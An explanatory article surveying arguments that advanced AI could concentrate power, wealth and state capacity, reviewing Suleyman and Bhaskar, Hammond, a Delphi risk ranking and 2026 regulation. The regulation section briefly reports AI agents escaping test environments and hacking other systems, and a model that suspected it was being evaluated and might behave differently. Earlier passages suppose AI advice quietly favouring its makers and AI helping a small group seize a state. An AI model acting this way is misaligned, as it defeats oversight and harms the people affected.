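# Concentration of power, wealth and state capacity from advanced AI: the arguments in recent books and essays

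## What concentration of power means and why AI might cause it

Power becomes concentrated when fewer people come to hold a growing share of the ability to decide what happens to others, and face fewer checks when they use it. Since 2023, economists, historians, policy researchers and at least one head of an AI company have argued in popular books and long essays that advanced artificial intelligence could cause this. Advanced AI here means systems that do most economically or militarily important mental work at least as well as skilled people; people who say "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "powerful AI" mean roughly the same thing. Some writers worry most about companies and some about governments, while others expect governments to lose control as capable AI spreads to everyone else.

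Power and wealth are already unequally distributed. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion and reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But a lot of power is still spread out. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

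Checks on power are harder to measure than money or votes, because scholars of authoritarian rule disagree about how rulers escape those checks. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes one school that sees such rulers weakening the courts, the press and the electorate, and another that sees them keeping these institutions and using them. If the second school is right even sometimes, a country can keep holding elections while power concentrates.

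### Four kinds of power

Economic power is control over money, property and production. Political power is the authority to make rules and have officials carry them out, and military power is command of organised force. Informational power is control over what people can find out and come to believe, and over what others know about them. The sociologist Michael Mann made a similar division in the 1980s. The division is useful because someone who holds one kind of power often lacks the others. For example, a billionaire cannot jail a critic, and a general may have no say over the budget.

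Control over information is a separate form of power. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, early theorists of dictatorship, listed channels of information alongside the means of force among the things such regimes centralise. 80,000 Hours raises a newer concern about AI, suggesting that people may come to depend on AI systems for advice and that this advice may quietly favour the companies that built those systems.

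One kind of power can help an organization gain another, as happened with the British East India Company. In the 17th century it was a private firm with trading posts on the Indian coast. It later maintained a large army, mostly of Indian soldiers called sepoys, and some local merchants and bankers gave the Company financial support because they saw a commercial opportunity in its rise, according to History Revealed's *The East India Company*. The army won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, and in August 1765 the Company obtained the right to tax Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. It spent the revenue on its trade and military operations, according to Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani*. Money had helped pay for an army, whose victories helped the Company win the right to tax, and the taxes then funded more trade and more military force. The politician Edmund Burke called the Company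 "a state in the guise of a merchant", a phrase quoted in History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study*. In an essay republished by Hinduism Today, the historian William Dalrymple writes that the Company effectively ruled Bengal with just 250 clerks and 20,000 locally recruited soldiers.

The Company's power had limits. A financial crisis hit it in 1772 and forced the British government to intervene, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. Despite its wealth, the Company also always needed people who could turn against it. In 1857 many of its own sepoys rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over its territories.

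### The need for people

Most of the recent authors assume that power has had limits because rulers and owners have always needed many people to work, fight, administer and obey. People who are needed can bargain, stall or refuse.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state the premise most generally in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence economies and states explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because neither can run without human labour and thought. Tax collection depends mostly on voluntary compliance. Officials have some discretion in applying the law, soldiers can refuse an order, and even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than elections, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

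80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to convince many people that it is worth doing, or at least tolerable.

AI would weaken this check by ordinary steps. A machine becomes good enough to do a job, and a firm or ministry adopts it because it is cheaper or faster. Competitors that keep their human staff fall behind, so they follow. Eventually the people who could have refused have been replaced, even if nobody involved wanted power over anyone. Some authors apply the idea to public finance, arguing that a government funded by AI profits has less reason to look after its taxpayers. Others apply it to force, arguing that a small group might seize a state with AI doing the work of soldiers and officials.

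There is some historical support for the premise that being needed gives people political power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite research by Van Noort which argues that factory employment favours democracy because it makes mass protest both likelier and harder to suppress. But being needed has often gained people very little. The cotton planters of the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no vote. Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling as something states provided because they depended on their citizens, and cite 2022 work by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, cite Paglayan's work of the same year for the point that undemocratic regimes can use schools to teach obedience. Both can be true. A ruler who needs people may give them a say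 or may train them to comply, and which of these happens depends a good deal on whether the people can organise. Being needed gives people leverage that they sometimes manage to use, so losing it would still matter.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Machines can already do a fair amount of this work. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks over many steps, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also settled long-standing open problems in mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But people are still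 needed, even in software, where one would expect them to become dispensable first. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that AI wrote most of its production code but that nearly nine in ten code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the development of the most capable AI models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that they accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid APIs. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the leading American models.

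The leading developers also hold stronger models than they release. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. This gives people inside these companies a tool that customers, rivals and regulators lack, and outsiders cannot easily judge how large the gap is. However, freely downloadable models lag by only months. As long as that lag stays short, no single developer has the lasting lead that the more extreme scenarios require.

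### Too little state and too much

Whether concentrated power would end up with companies or governments depends partly on how capable governments are. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce its laws and provide services. Dincecco and Wang define it more broadly, as the state's ability to attain its policy goals, whatever they are. Researchers can't observe state capacity directly, so they infer it from measures such as tax revenue, census quality and the spread of post offices.

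Too little state capacity is dangerous. Without a state, people can keep order by threatening revenge, but one killing may start a feud, and staying poor can be safer than owning something others envy. Dincecco and Wang quote an estimate by the psychologist Steven Pinker that the yearly death rate in stateless societies exceeded 500 per 100,000 people, against about 10 homicides per 100,000 in the United States of the 1970s and 1980s. Building capacity by force alone seems to work badly. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a large military campaign to retake an area from an armed group worsened violence against civilians and left a power vacuum nearby.

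A strong state poses a different danger, because the tax offices, registers and police that protect people can also be used against them. James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then be obliged to control itself.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the space between these dangers the "narrow corridor". Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they place an absent Leviathan, too weak to protect anyone, on one side and a despotic Leviathan, which society cannot restrain, on the other. They class the state in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as absent, those in China and Iran as despotic, and those in Britain and the United States as "shackled", meaning strong but held in check. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces these placements using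 AI models as judges, but this is weak confirmation because the models may well have learned the scheme from their training text. A country stays in the corridor only while its society's ability to organise keeps pace with the state.

AI could make a country's government too strong or too weak. Bullock and colleagues expect it to make surveillance and control far cheaper for governments, but also to give private groups abilities that overwhelm governments. Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's two co-authors, had earlier argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* that slow governments will break up or shrink to a few core functions. Reducing one danger can increase the other. 80,000 Hours observes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Bengal faced both dangers in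 the 1760s, when the old imperial state was too weak to keep the East India Company out and the people of Bengal then had little means of restraining it.

### How experts rank the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues make the broadest recent attempt to compare this danger with other AI risks. They ran a Delphi study, in which panel members give anonymous ratings, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise. Of the 272 experts on the panel, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures.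 Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

"Power centralization" came fourth in average severity. Here are the top five, with governments and companies carrying on as they are:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
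| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The 18% fell to 11% with countermeasures. Each panel member could also name three top concerns from the full list, and 23.5% chose power centralization, which ranked second after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These results show that people who study AI risk put concentrated power in the same class as AI-assisted weapons, and doubt that modest measures would remove the danger. The exact rank means little because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The 18% estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 25%, and it covers more than dictatorship. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy, and the risk was defined to include unfair distribution of benefits as well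 as concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that there are no historical base rates for this risk. They also explain the risk's persistence partly by the argument that people in power have needed other people, so the ranking is not an independent test of that argument.

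### When concentration becomes a catastrophe

A country where power is concentrated can still be a tolerable place to live, and the concentration might even have benefits. A single AI developer would have no rival to race against and so less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer people with access to dangerous technology would mean fewer chances of misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a failure involving AI could become a permanent disaster if the harm spreads widely and attempts to intervene, and to preserve or restore what was lost, all fail. One possible outcome is what the paper calls permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people survive and prosper. This need not begin with a sudden disaster, but handing authority to AI does not count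 as permanent disempowerment as long as people keep institutions that can revise the arrangement.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a disaster catastrophic if it affects something like a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential if recovery is impossible, as under a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. By this standard, the East India Company's rule in Bengal was a regional disaster from which recovery was possible, because Parliament could still intervene.

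The argument that AI is different depends heavily on the claim that the usual ways of correcting concentrated power would fail. Strikes and uprisings would be far less effective once machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems might keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death, and a single world power would face no foreign rival. 80,000 Hours lists these possibilities and also gives reasons they may never arise. AI may turn out less powerful than expected, competition may keep good models in many hands, and would-be usurpers might not trust their own AI. The people who hold power today, including voters, also have strong motives to defend it. No regime has ever been able to do without people, so the claim that one would last indefinitely is an inference from how past regimes fell. There is direct evidence for the harm, however, since the Khmer Rouge killed about a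 quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979 without AI.

### Nine arguments

The authors below disagree about who would gain the power, and about which of these steps is the likeliest.

| Author | Year | Kind of text | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | 2023 | Book | AI and biotechnology will spread fast and weaken the nation-states that have to contain them |
| Hammond | 2023 | Essay series | AI will let people bypass slow governments, or make governments too strong |
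| Acemoglu and Johnson | 2023 | Book | New technology benefits most people only if they have a say in how it is used |
| Trammell and Patel | 2025 | Essay | If machines replace labour, wealth will gather with those who own capital |
| Drago and Laine | 2025 | Essay series | Governments and firms that no longer need workers will stop investing in them |
| Kurz | 2026 | Book | Monopoly profits from technology turn into political influence |
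| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | 2025 | Research report | A small group could seize a state with AI in place of human supporters |
| Amodei | 2026 | Essay | Governments, and AI companies too, could use powerful AI to dominate others |
| Lepore; Schneier and Sanders | 2026; 2025 | Two books | Lepore: machines and their owners are displacing self-government. Schneier and Sanders: AI can help or harm democracy, depending on who controls it |

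## Suleyman and Bhaskar: technology that weakens the nation-state

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, will spread so quickly and cheaply that they will weaken the governments that have to control them. Mustafa Suleyman, who narrates the book, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Michael Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. Suleyman has a commercial interest in people believing AI is powerful, and he concedes that his background biases his view of its importance.

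### The bargain between citizens and the state

Suleyman and Bhaskar start from what they call the grand bargain, in which citizens let the state hold a monopoly on the right to use force. In return, they expect it to keep order, provide public services and put new technology to good use while limiting the harm. The bargain also restrains the state. Wally Boston's chapter-by-chapter review, *The Coming Wave*, quotes Suleyman as writing that checks, balances and redistribution can contain centralised power. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor.

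Suleyman and Bhaskar think states are already poorly equipped to keep their side of the bargain. In Boston's account, they point out that since 2010 more countries have moved away from democracy than towards it, and that distrust, stagnant incomes and populism make governing harder. AI and biotechnology would add new shocks, including cyberattacks, convincing fake videos, laboratory accidents and job losses. One shock can make another harder to handle. For example, people who lose their jobs pay less income tax and need more support, which leaves the government with less money to deal with other shocks.

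However, the evidence about democracy doesn't quite show that states are weak. A government that takes over the courts and the press becomes less democratic, but its police and tax offices may work as well as before. The state is less restrained, and its capacity may even have grown.

### Why the technology is hard to contain

Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology, and they think it has rarely worked. Nearly every important invention, from the plough to the phone, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread, often with effects its maker never intended. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from the book, gives the example of Johannes Gutenberg, who wanted to make money printing Bibles and helped start the Reformation. The Ottoman Empire tried to restrict printing and failed. Nuclear weapons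 are a partial exception, since only a few states have them.

This history is somewhat selective, because an invention that never spread is unlikely to appear on a list of important ones. Still, it is hard to think of a cheap, widely useful technology that governments held back for long.

Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI and synthetic biology to be even harder to contain because of four features. The first, which they call asymmetry, is that a small group can have an effect out of all proportion to its size. Suleyman describes a seminar at which a professor said that a single person probably now had the capacity to kill a billion people, because machines for making DNA fit on a garage bench and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. Making and spreading a working pathogen is much harder than buying such a machine, but good AI advice could make it easier, and a government would have to stop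 every person who tried.

"Hyper-evolution" is very fast development, which can make rules obsolete soon after officials write them. "Omni-use" means that one system serves many purposes. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay by Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, points out that the same systems that drive cars can drive tanks, and that an AI built to diagnose diseases might be able to create one. Banning the dangerous use may therefore mean losing the good one. Autonomy means that a system acts without a person approving each step, so even its makers can't fully predict what it will do.

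Governments and companies also have strong reasons to keep going. Countries fear falling behind rivals, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers publish much of their work openly. In 2023 Suleyman expected AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. His forecast looked bold at the time but has held up fairly well.

### Concentrated and scattered at once

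In their chapter on the future of nations, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that power will become more centralised and more decentralised at the same time. They expect huge new companies and stronger authoritarian governments, but also groups that can live largely outside the state.

Suleyman and Bhaskar use the stirrup to illustrate how a small invention can rearrange a society. A review in Foreign Policy In Focus singles out this analogy for criticism. The best-known version of the story is from the American historian Lynn White, who argued in 1962 that the stirrup had led to feudalism. As Hemming explains in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, White reasoned that stirrups braced a rider, who could then strike much harder with a lance. In White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel recognised this in the 730s and shifted his army from foot soldiers to cavalry. Warhorses were expensive to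 keep, so he gave land to men who agreed to fight on horseback, and landed warriors came to dominate Europe. If AI works like White's stirrup, it will first change who can use force effectively, and society will then reorganise around those people.

Most military historians now reject White's account. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach and D. A. Bullough published evidence from medieval sources that refuted most of it. Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, later tested a reconstructed Roman saddle on her own horse and helped show that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but still fought the Normans at Hastings without them. In *The Stirrup Controversy*, Sloan (1994) notes that societies outside France used armoured cavalry with stirrups but never developed feudalism.

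Societies with quite different political systems therefore used the stirrup, and people adopted it slowly. This supports the complaint in Foreign Policy In Focus that Suleyman focuses on how technology shapes politics and pays too little attention to the reverse. Suleyman and Bhaskar do write that whether a technology fails society depends on how people govern and use it. Their argument about AI could be right even if they are wrong about the eighth century, but the stirrup is poor evidence for it.

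Their historical example of concentration is the East India Company. They think AI could give today's largest companies comparable reach, because an organisation is a kind of intelligence and machines could do more and more of the work of running one. According to Boston, they put the combined revenues of the world's 500 largest companies at 44% of world GDP. This comparison exaggerates the companies' share of the economy, because revenue counts the same goods each time one firm sells to another, whereas GDP counts only the value each firm adds. Today's large companies also lack the army and the right to tax that allowed the East India Company to govern.

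Suleyman and Bhaskar's example of power scattering is Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, which also provides services and works like a state within a state. They think AI, cheap robots and clean energy could make such organisations more common, because a small community could run its own schools, clinics and power supply. But Hezbollah grew without AI and with a lot of Iranian money and weapons. Its history shows that an armed group can take over some functions of a weak state, but not that cheap technology creates such groups.

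A prediction that power will both concentrate and scatter could fit almost any outcome, so testing it requires specifying which kinds of power will concentrate and which will scatter. For example, the ability to do things, including harmful things, might spread to millions of people while a few companies keep control of the best models. The answer also depends on whose point of view one takes. Power in Lebanon has scattered from the government's point of view, but a resident of an area that Hezbollah controls may find it quite concentrated, since residents can't vote the militia out.

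Suleyman has stressed different halves of the prediction at different times. In a 2023 essay for PoliticsHome, he described the past 500 years as a steady spread of power and expected the "cost" of power to fall faster than ever. That year he also wrote, with Bremmer, that a handful of companies controlled every aspect of AI outside China, and that they might keep their advantage or lose it to many smaller rivals. In both essays, governments are losing control, the part of the prediction Suleyman holds most consistently.

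### The dilemma and the ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that once dangerous abilities are available to everyone, someone will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. A government could try to prevent this by watching everybody all the time, and AI makes that cheaper too. Boston reports that China already has half of the world's surveillance cameras. Suleyman and Bhaskar also reject giving up the technology, because they think societies that stop innovating tend to become unstable and collapse. They call the situation a dilemma, with catastrophe on one side, a surveillance state on the other, and a "narrow path" between them that becomes harder to follow as the technology gets cheaper.

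Preventing catastrophe may not require watching everybody. Some dangerous projects depend on a few suppliers, and a government can watch the suppliers instead. For example, a company that sells custom DNA can check orders against known pathogens without anyone reading its customers' email. Partial safeguards like this can reduce the risk without total surveillance. They get harder to apply when people can make DNA at home, so Suleyman and Bhaskar are right that delay makes things worse.

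Bhaskar and Suleyman's own plan relies partly on safeguards like this. Their summary of *The Coming Wave* lists ten concentric layers. The inner three are technical safety measures, audits to check that these work, and the use of choke points in the supply of technology to buy time for regulators. Next, they want critics of AI to help build it, companies to adopt structures that discourage a reckless race, and governments to license and monitor the technology and sign treaties about it. The last three layers are a more cautious culture among researchers, popular movements that press for change, and an effort to make all the other measures fit together.

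Reviewers have found this plan less convincing than the warning. Captain Brad Worley, in a review for Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would involve. In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs object to Suleyman's call for an "Apollo program" on safety. Borrowing an old contrast, they think international AI safety is much more like ending poverty than putting a man on the moon. That seems right about the programme as a whole, but audits and export controls are far more ordinary measures, and governments don't need to agree on everything else before using them.

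A more basic problem is that the plan depends on the nation-state, which Suleyman and Bhaskar spend much of the book describing as failing. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, raise a version of this objection. They accept the danger but think Suleyman is wrong to put so much hope in strengthening the nation-state, because they doubt that any single state can contain technologies that almost anyone will be able to use. They argue that countries would have to cooperate and give up some sovereignty, in the extreme case by forming an international government.

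The best reply is that international agreements still need capable states. A treaty on dangerous biology achieves little unless each government that signs it can inspect the laboratories on its territory and punish violations. Suleyman and Bhaskar include treaties among their ten steps, so they don't expect any country to manage alone. A weakened government can still be better placed than anyone else to do the job, but the strength of this reply depends on how much governments can still do.

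### How far AI has scattered

In August 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman expected open models to trail the leading ones by two or three years, but the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

American startups and large companies are adopting these Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise, according to a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on November 20, 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

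The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. Suleyman would probably have mixed feelings about that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said openly releasing every new generation of frontier models would probably bring a "rapid proliferation of power" and give small groups abilities like those of a state. He was talking about future models, not those of 2023.

The short delay is good evidence that AI is spreading. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, and a firm that runs its own copy doesn't need an American developer's permission to keep using it. But running a model doesn't give a firm the ability to make the next one. Only a few companies train the leading open-weight models, and they could stop releasing them.

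Those companies may also depend on the leading American ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters quotes a US official saying Washington sees this as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). If the official is right, the gap could widen as American companies keep more of their strongest models to themselves.

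Computing power is spread much less widely than AI models. A person who downloads a model can run a few copies at once, while the owner of a large data centre can run an enormous number. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest data centre, can draw 946 megawatts, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Someone planning a biological attack may need only one copy of a good model as an adviser, so the spread of models matters most for that danger. But few organisations can run the many copies needed to replace the workforce of a company or a ministry.

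### What governments did in 2026

Bremmer and Suleyman also predicted that a handful of companies would largely determine the course of AI for the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. Governments have since gained considerable legal power over those companies. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main laws.

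| Law | Applies from | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
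| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers must also have an independent audit every year, from 2028 |

Europe's maximum fines are far larger than New York's. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, so the company brings in the equivalent of New York's maximum first fine about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. The American state laws may matter more for the information they produce than for their fines, because a regulator told of an incident within 72 hours can at least start asking questions.

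Regulators have started making inquiries under their existing powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The case may test the limits of the law, because some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026). In July, the EU gave companies more time to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

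The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency didn't need a new AI law to do this, because it could already investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

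So governments do have some power over the largest AI companies. But a subpoena only obtains documents or testimony, the investigation is still only planned, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 on the basis of its own tests. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards, Reuters reported. The law may have influenced the decision, since companies may be stricter with themselves when they expect regulators to look. But OpenAI made the decision itself, much as Bremmer and Suleyman predicted.

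They also wrote in 2023 that governments neither understood nor controlled AI. Governments now understand it rather better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Officials can therefore examine a frontier model before the public gets it, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently at other times.

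Some governments also choose not to regulate much. President Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Suleyman and Bhaskar's argument is mostly about governments that are unable to regulate, rather than unwilling.

Bremmer has since written about the "fusion" of technology companies' power with that of the state, in an article he introduced in GZERO Media. If governments and AI companies work together closely enough, ordinary people could lose power to both without the state weakening.

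## Hammond: a state that is bypassed or becomes too strong

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, also expects AI to weaken governments, but his reasons come from economics. His 2023 essay series for the foundation, *AI and Leviathan*, opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People might get used to having no privacy, wear lead underwear, or let the government ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. Life couldn't go on as before, even if everybody wanted it to, because nobody could trust the others to leave their glasses at home. Hammond thinks AI is similar because it finds information in data that used to be meaningless, for example by identifying people from the way they walk.

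### Transaction costs and the size of the state

Hammond's second essay applies an idea from the economist Ronald Coase to governments. In 1937 Coase asked why companies have employees at all, when they could buy each task from a contractor. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because someone has to find the contractor, agree a price, check the work and enforce the agreement. When these "transaction costs" are high, it is cheaper to hire people and tell them what to do.

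Hammond thinks this also explains much of what governments do. People could in principle own rights to clean air and sell factories permission to pollute it. But a factory with a million neighbours can't negotiate with each of them, so the government taxes pollution instead. If AI agents could carry out a million negotiations cheaply, there would be less need for the tax.

The theory alone doesn't predict that governments will shrink, because they have transaction costs too. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railways and the telegraph spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the bureaucracy grew.

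Hammond nevertheless expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society. He thinks private firms will adopt it much faster, and constitutions restrict governments more than firms. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, American police might be unable to use it on suspects, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. But an employer could secretly record a job applicant's face and analyse it later. A federal law restricts lie detector tests by employers, but Hammond doubts that anyone could enforce it against hidden recordings.

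### The printing press

Hammond expects AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. In his account, the English Civil War of the 1640s broke out just as printing was taking off. Religious radicals could suddenly publish what they liked and find others who agreed, while Parliament was challenging the king's authority. The fighting ended in the king's execution, and Hammond thinks similar upheavals across Europe eventually produced the modern nation-state.

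Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but they had mostly gone by 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that enforced them. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The earlier date suits his argument better, because it puts the flood of pamphlets before the war. A bigger problem is that printing had reached England in 1476, and king and Parliament were also fighting over taxes and control of the army. If AI resembles printing, the upheaval could take generations and depend heavily on other conflicts. Hammond expects a similar transition in much less time. That is plausible given how fast AI has spread, but the history of printing isn't evidence for the faster pace.

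### How people bypass the state

Hammond's central prediction in the third essay is that people and firms will start to bypass the government, getting from private technology what they used to get through the state. One can call this disintermediation of the state.

Hammond's example is ride-hailing. Someone who gets into a stranger's car can't easily tell whether the driver is safe or the fare is fair. Cities dealt with this by licensing taxis and regulating fares. Then Uber and Lyft let passengers see a driver's ratings, follow the route on a map and agree the price in advance, so passengers no longer relied on the taxi licence. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Passengers could switch without the city having to repeal its taxi rules.

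He expects the same in many other areas if governments fail to adapt, and calls the result "techno-feudalist". Families would leave public schools for AI tutors, and neighbourhoods would buy their own drones and facial-recognition cameras. Cities would eventually become company towns that pay for security out of land rents. By the 2040s, the United States would be a failed state apart from scattered small jurisdictions, some of them flourishing. Hammond presents this scenario as informed speculation about what happens if the US government barely changes.

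The ride-hailing example is weaker than it looks. Uber drivers in New York need a licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers. The apps took over part of the commission's work, but the commission then began regulating the apps. A government that loses a function may therefore keep its authority over whoever takes it on.

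Hammond also thinks private providers can be easier to trust than governments, because they have reputations, competitors and contracts, and because dissatisfied customers can leave. But in his scenario, people who can't afford private security rarely travel outside city limits except between secure zones. A resident who can't safely leave a company town and has no vote in it is under more concentrated power than before, even though the national government has become weaker.

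### Overloaded courts and agencies

AI makes it easy to write a lawsuit or an application, but an official still has to read it. Hammond compares the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. In his scenario for 2032 to 2035, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and civil and commercial disputes move to private arbitration by AI judges. Tax audits collapse as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. New medicines pile up at the drug regulator, and people buy them on grey markets.

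Lawsuits have risen much sooner than Hammond predicted. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer brought about 11% of cases for two decades, then 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. They filed about 23,000 lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

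Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. But the increase is concentrated in cases that mostly require a well-organised account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit complaints. It is essentially absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which need an expert. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged one of the 800 from before ChatGPT and 18% of those from early 2026.

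Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts objects that hard times can also send people to court. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he notes that consumer debt and defaults have risen, and that self-represented filings rose nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession. The increase since 2019 is much larger, at 62%. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) shows that in the 89 main federal districts, the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, through both the recession and the pandemic. AI is therefore probably the main cause of the recent increase.

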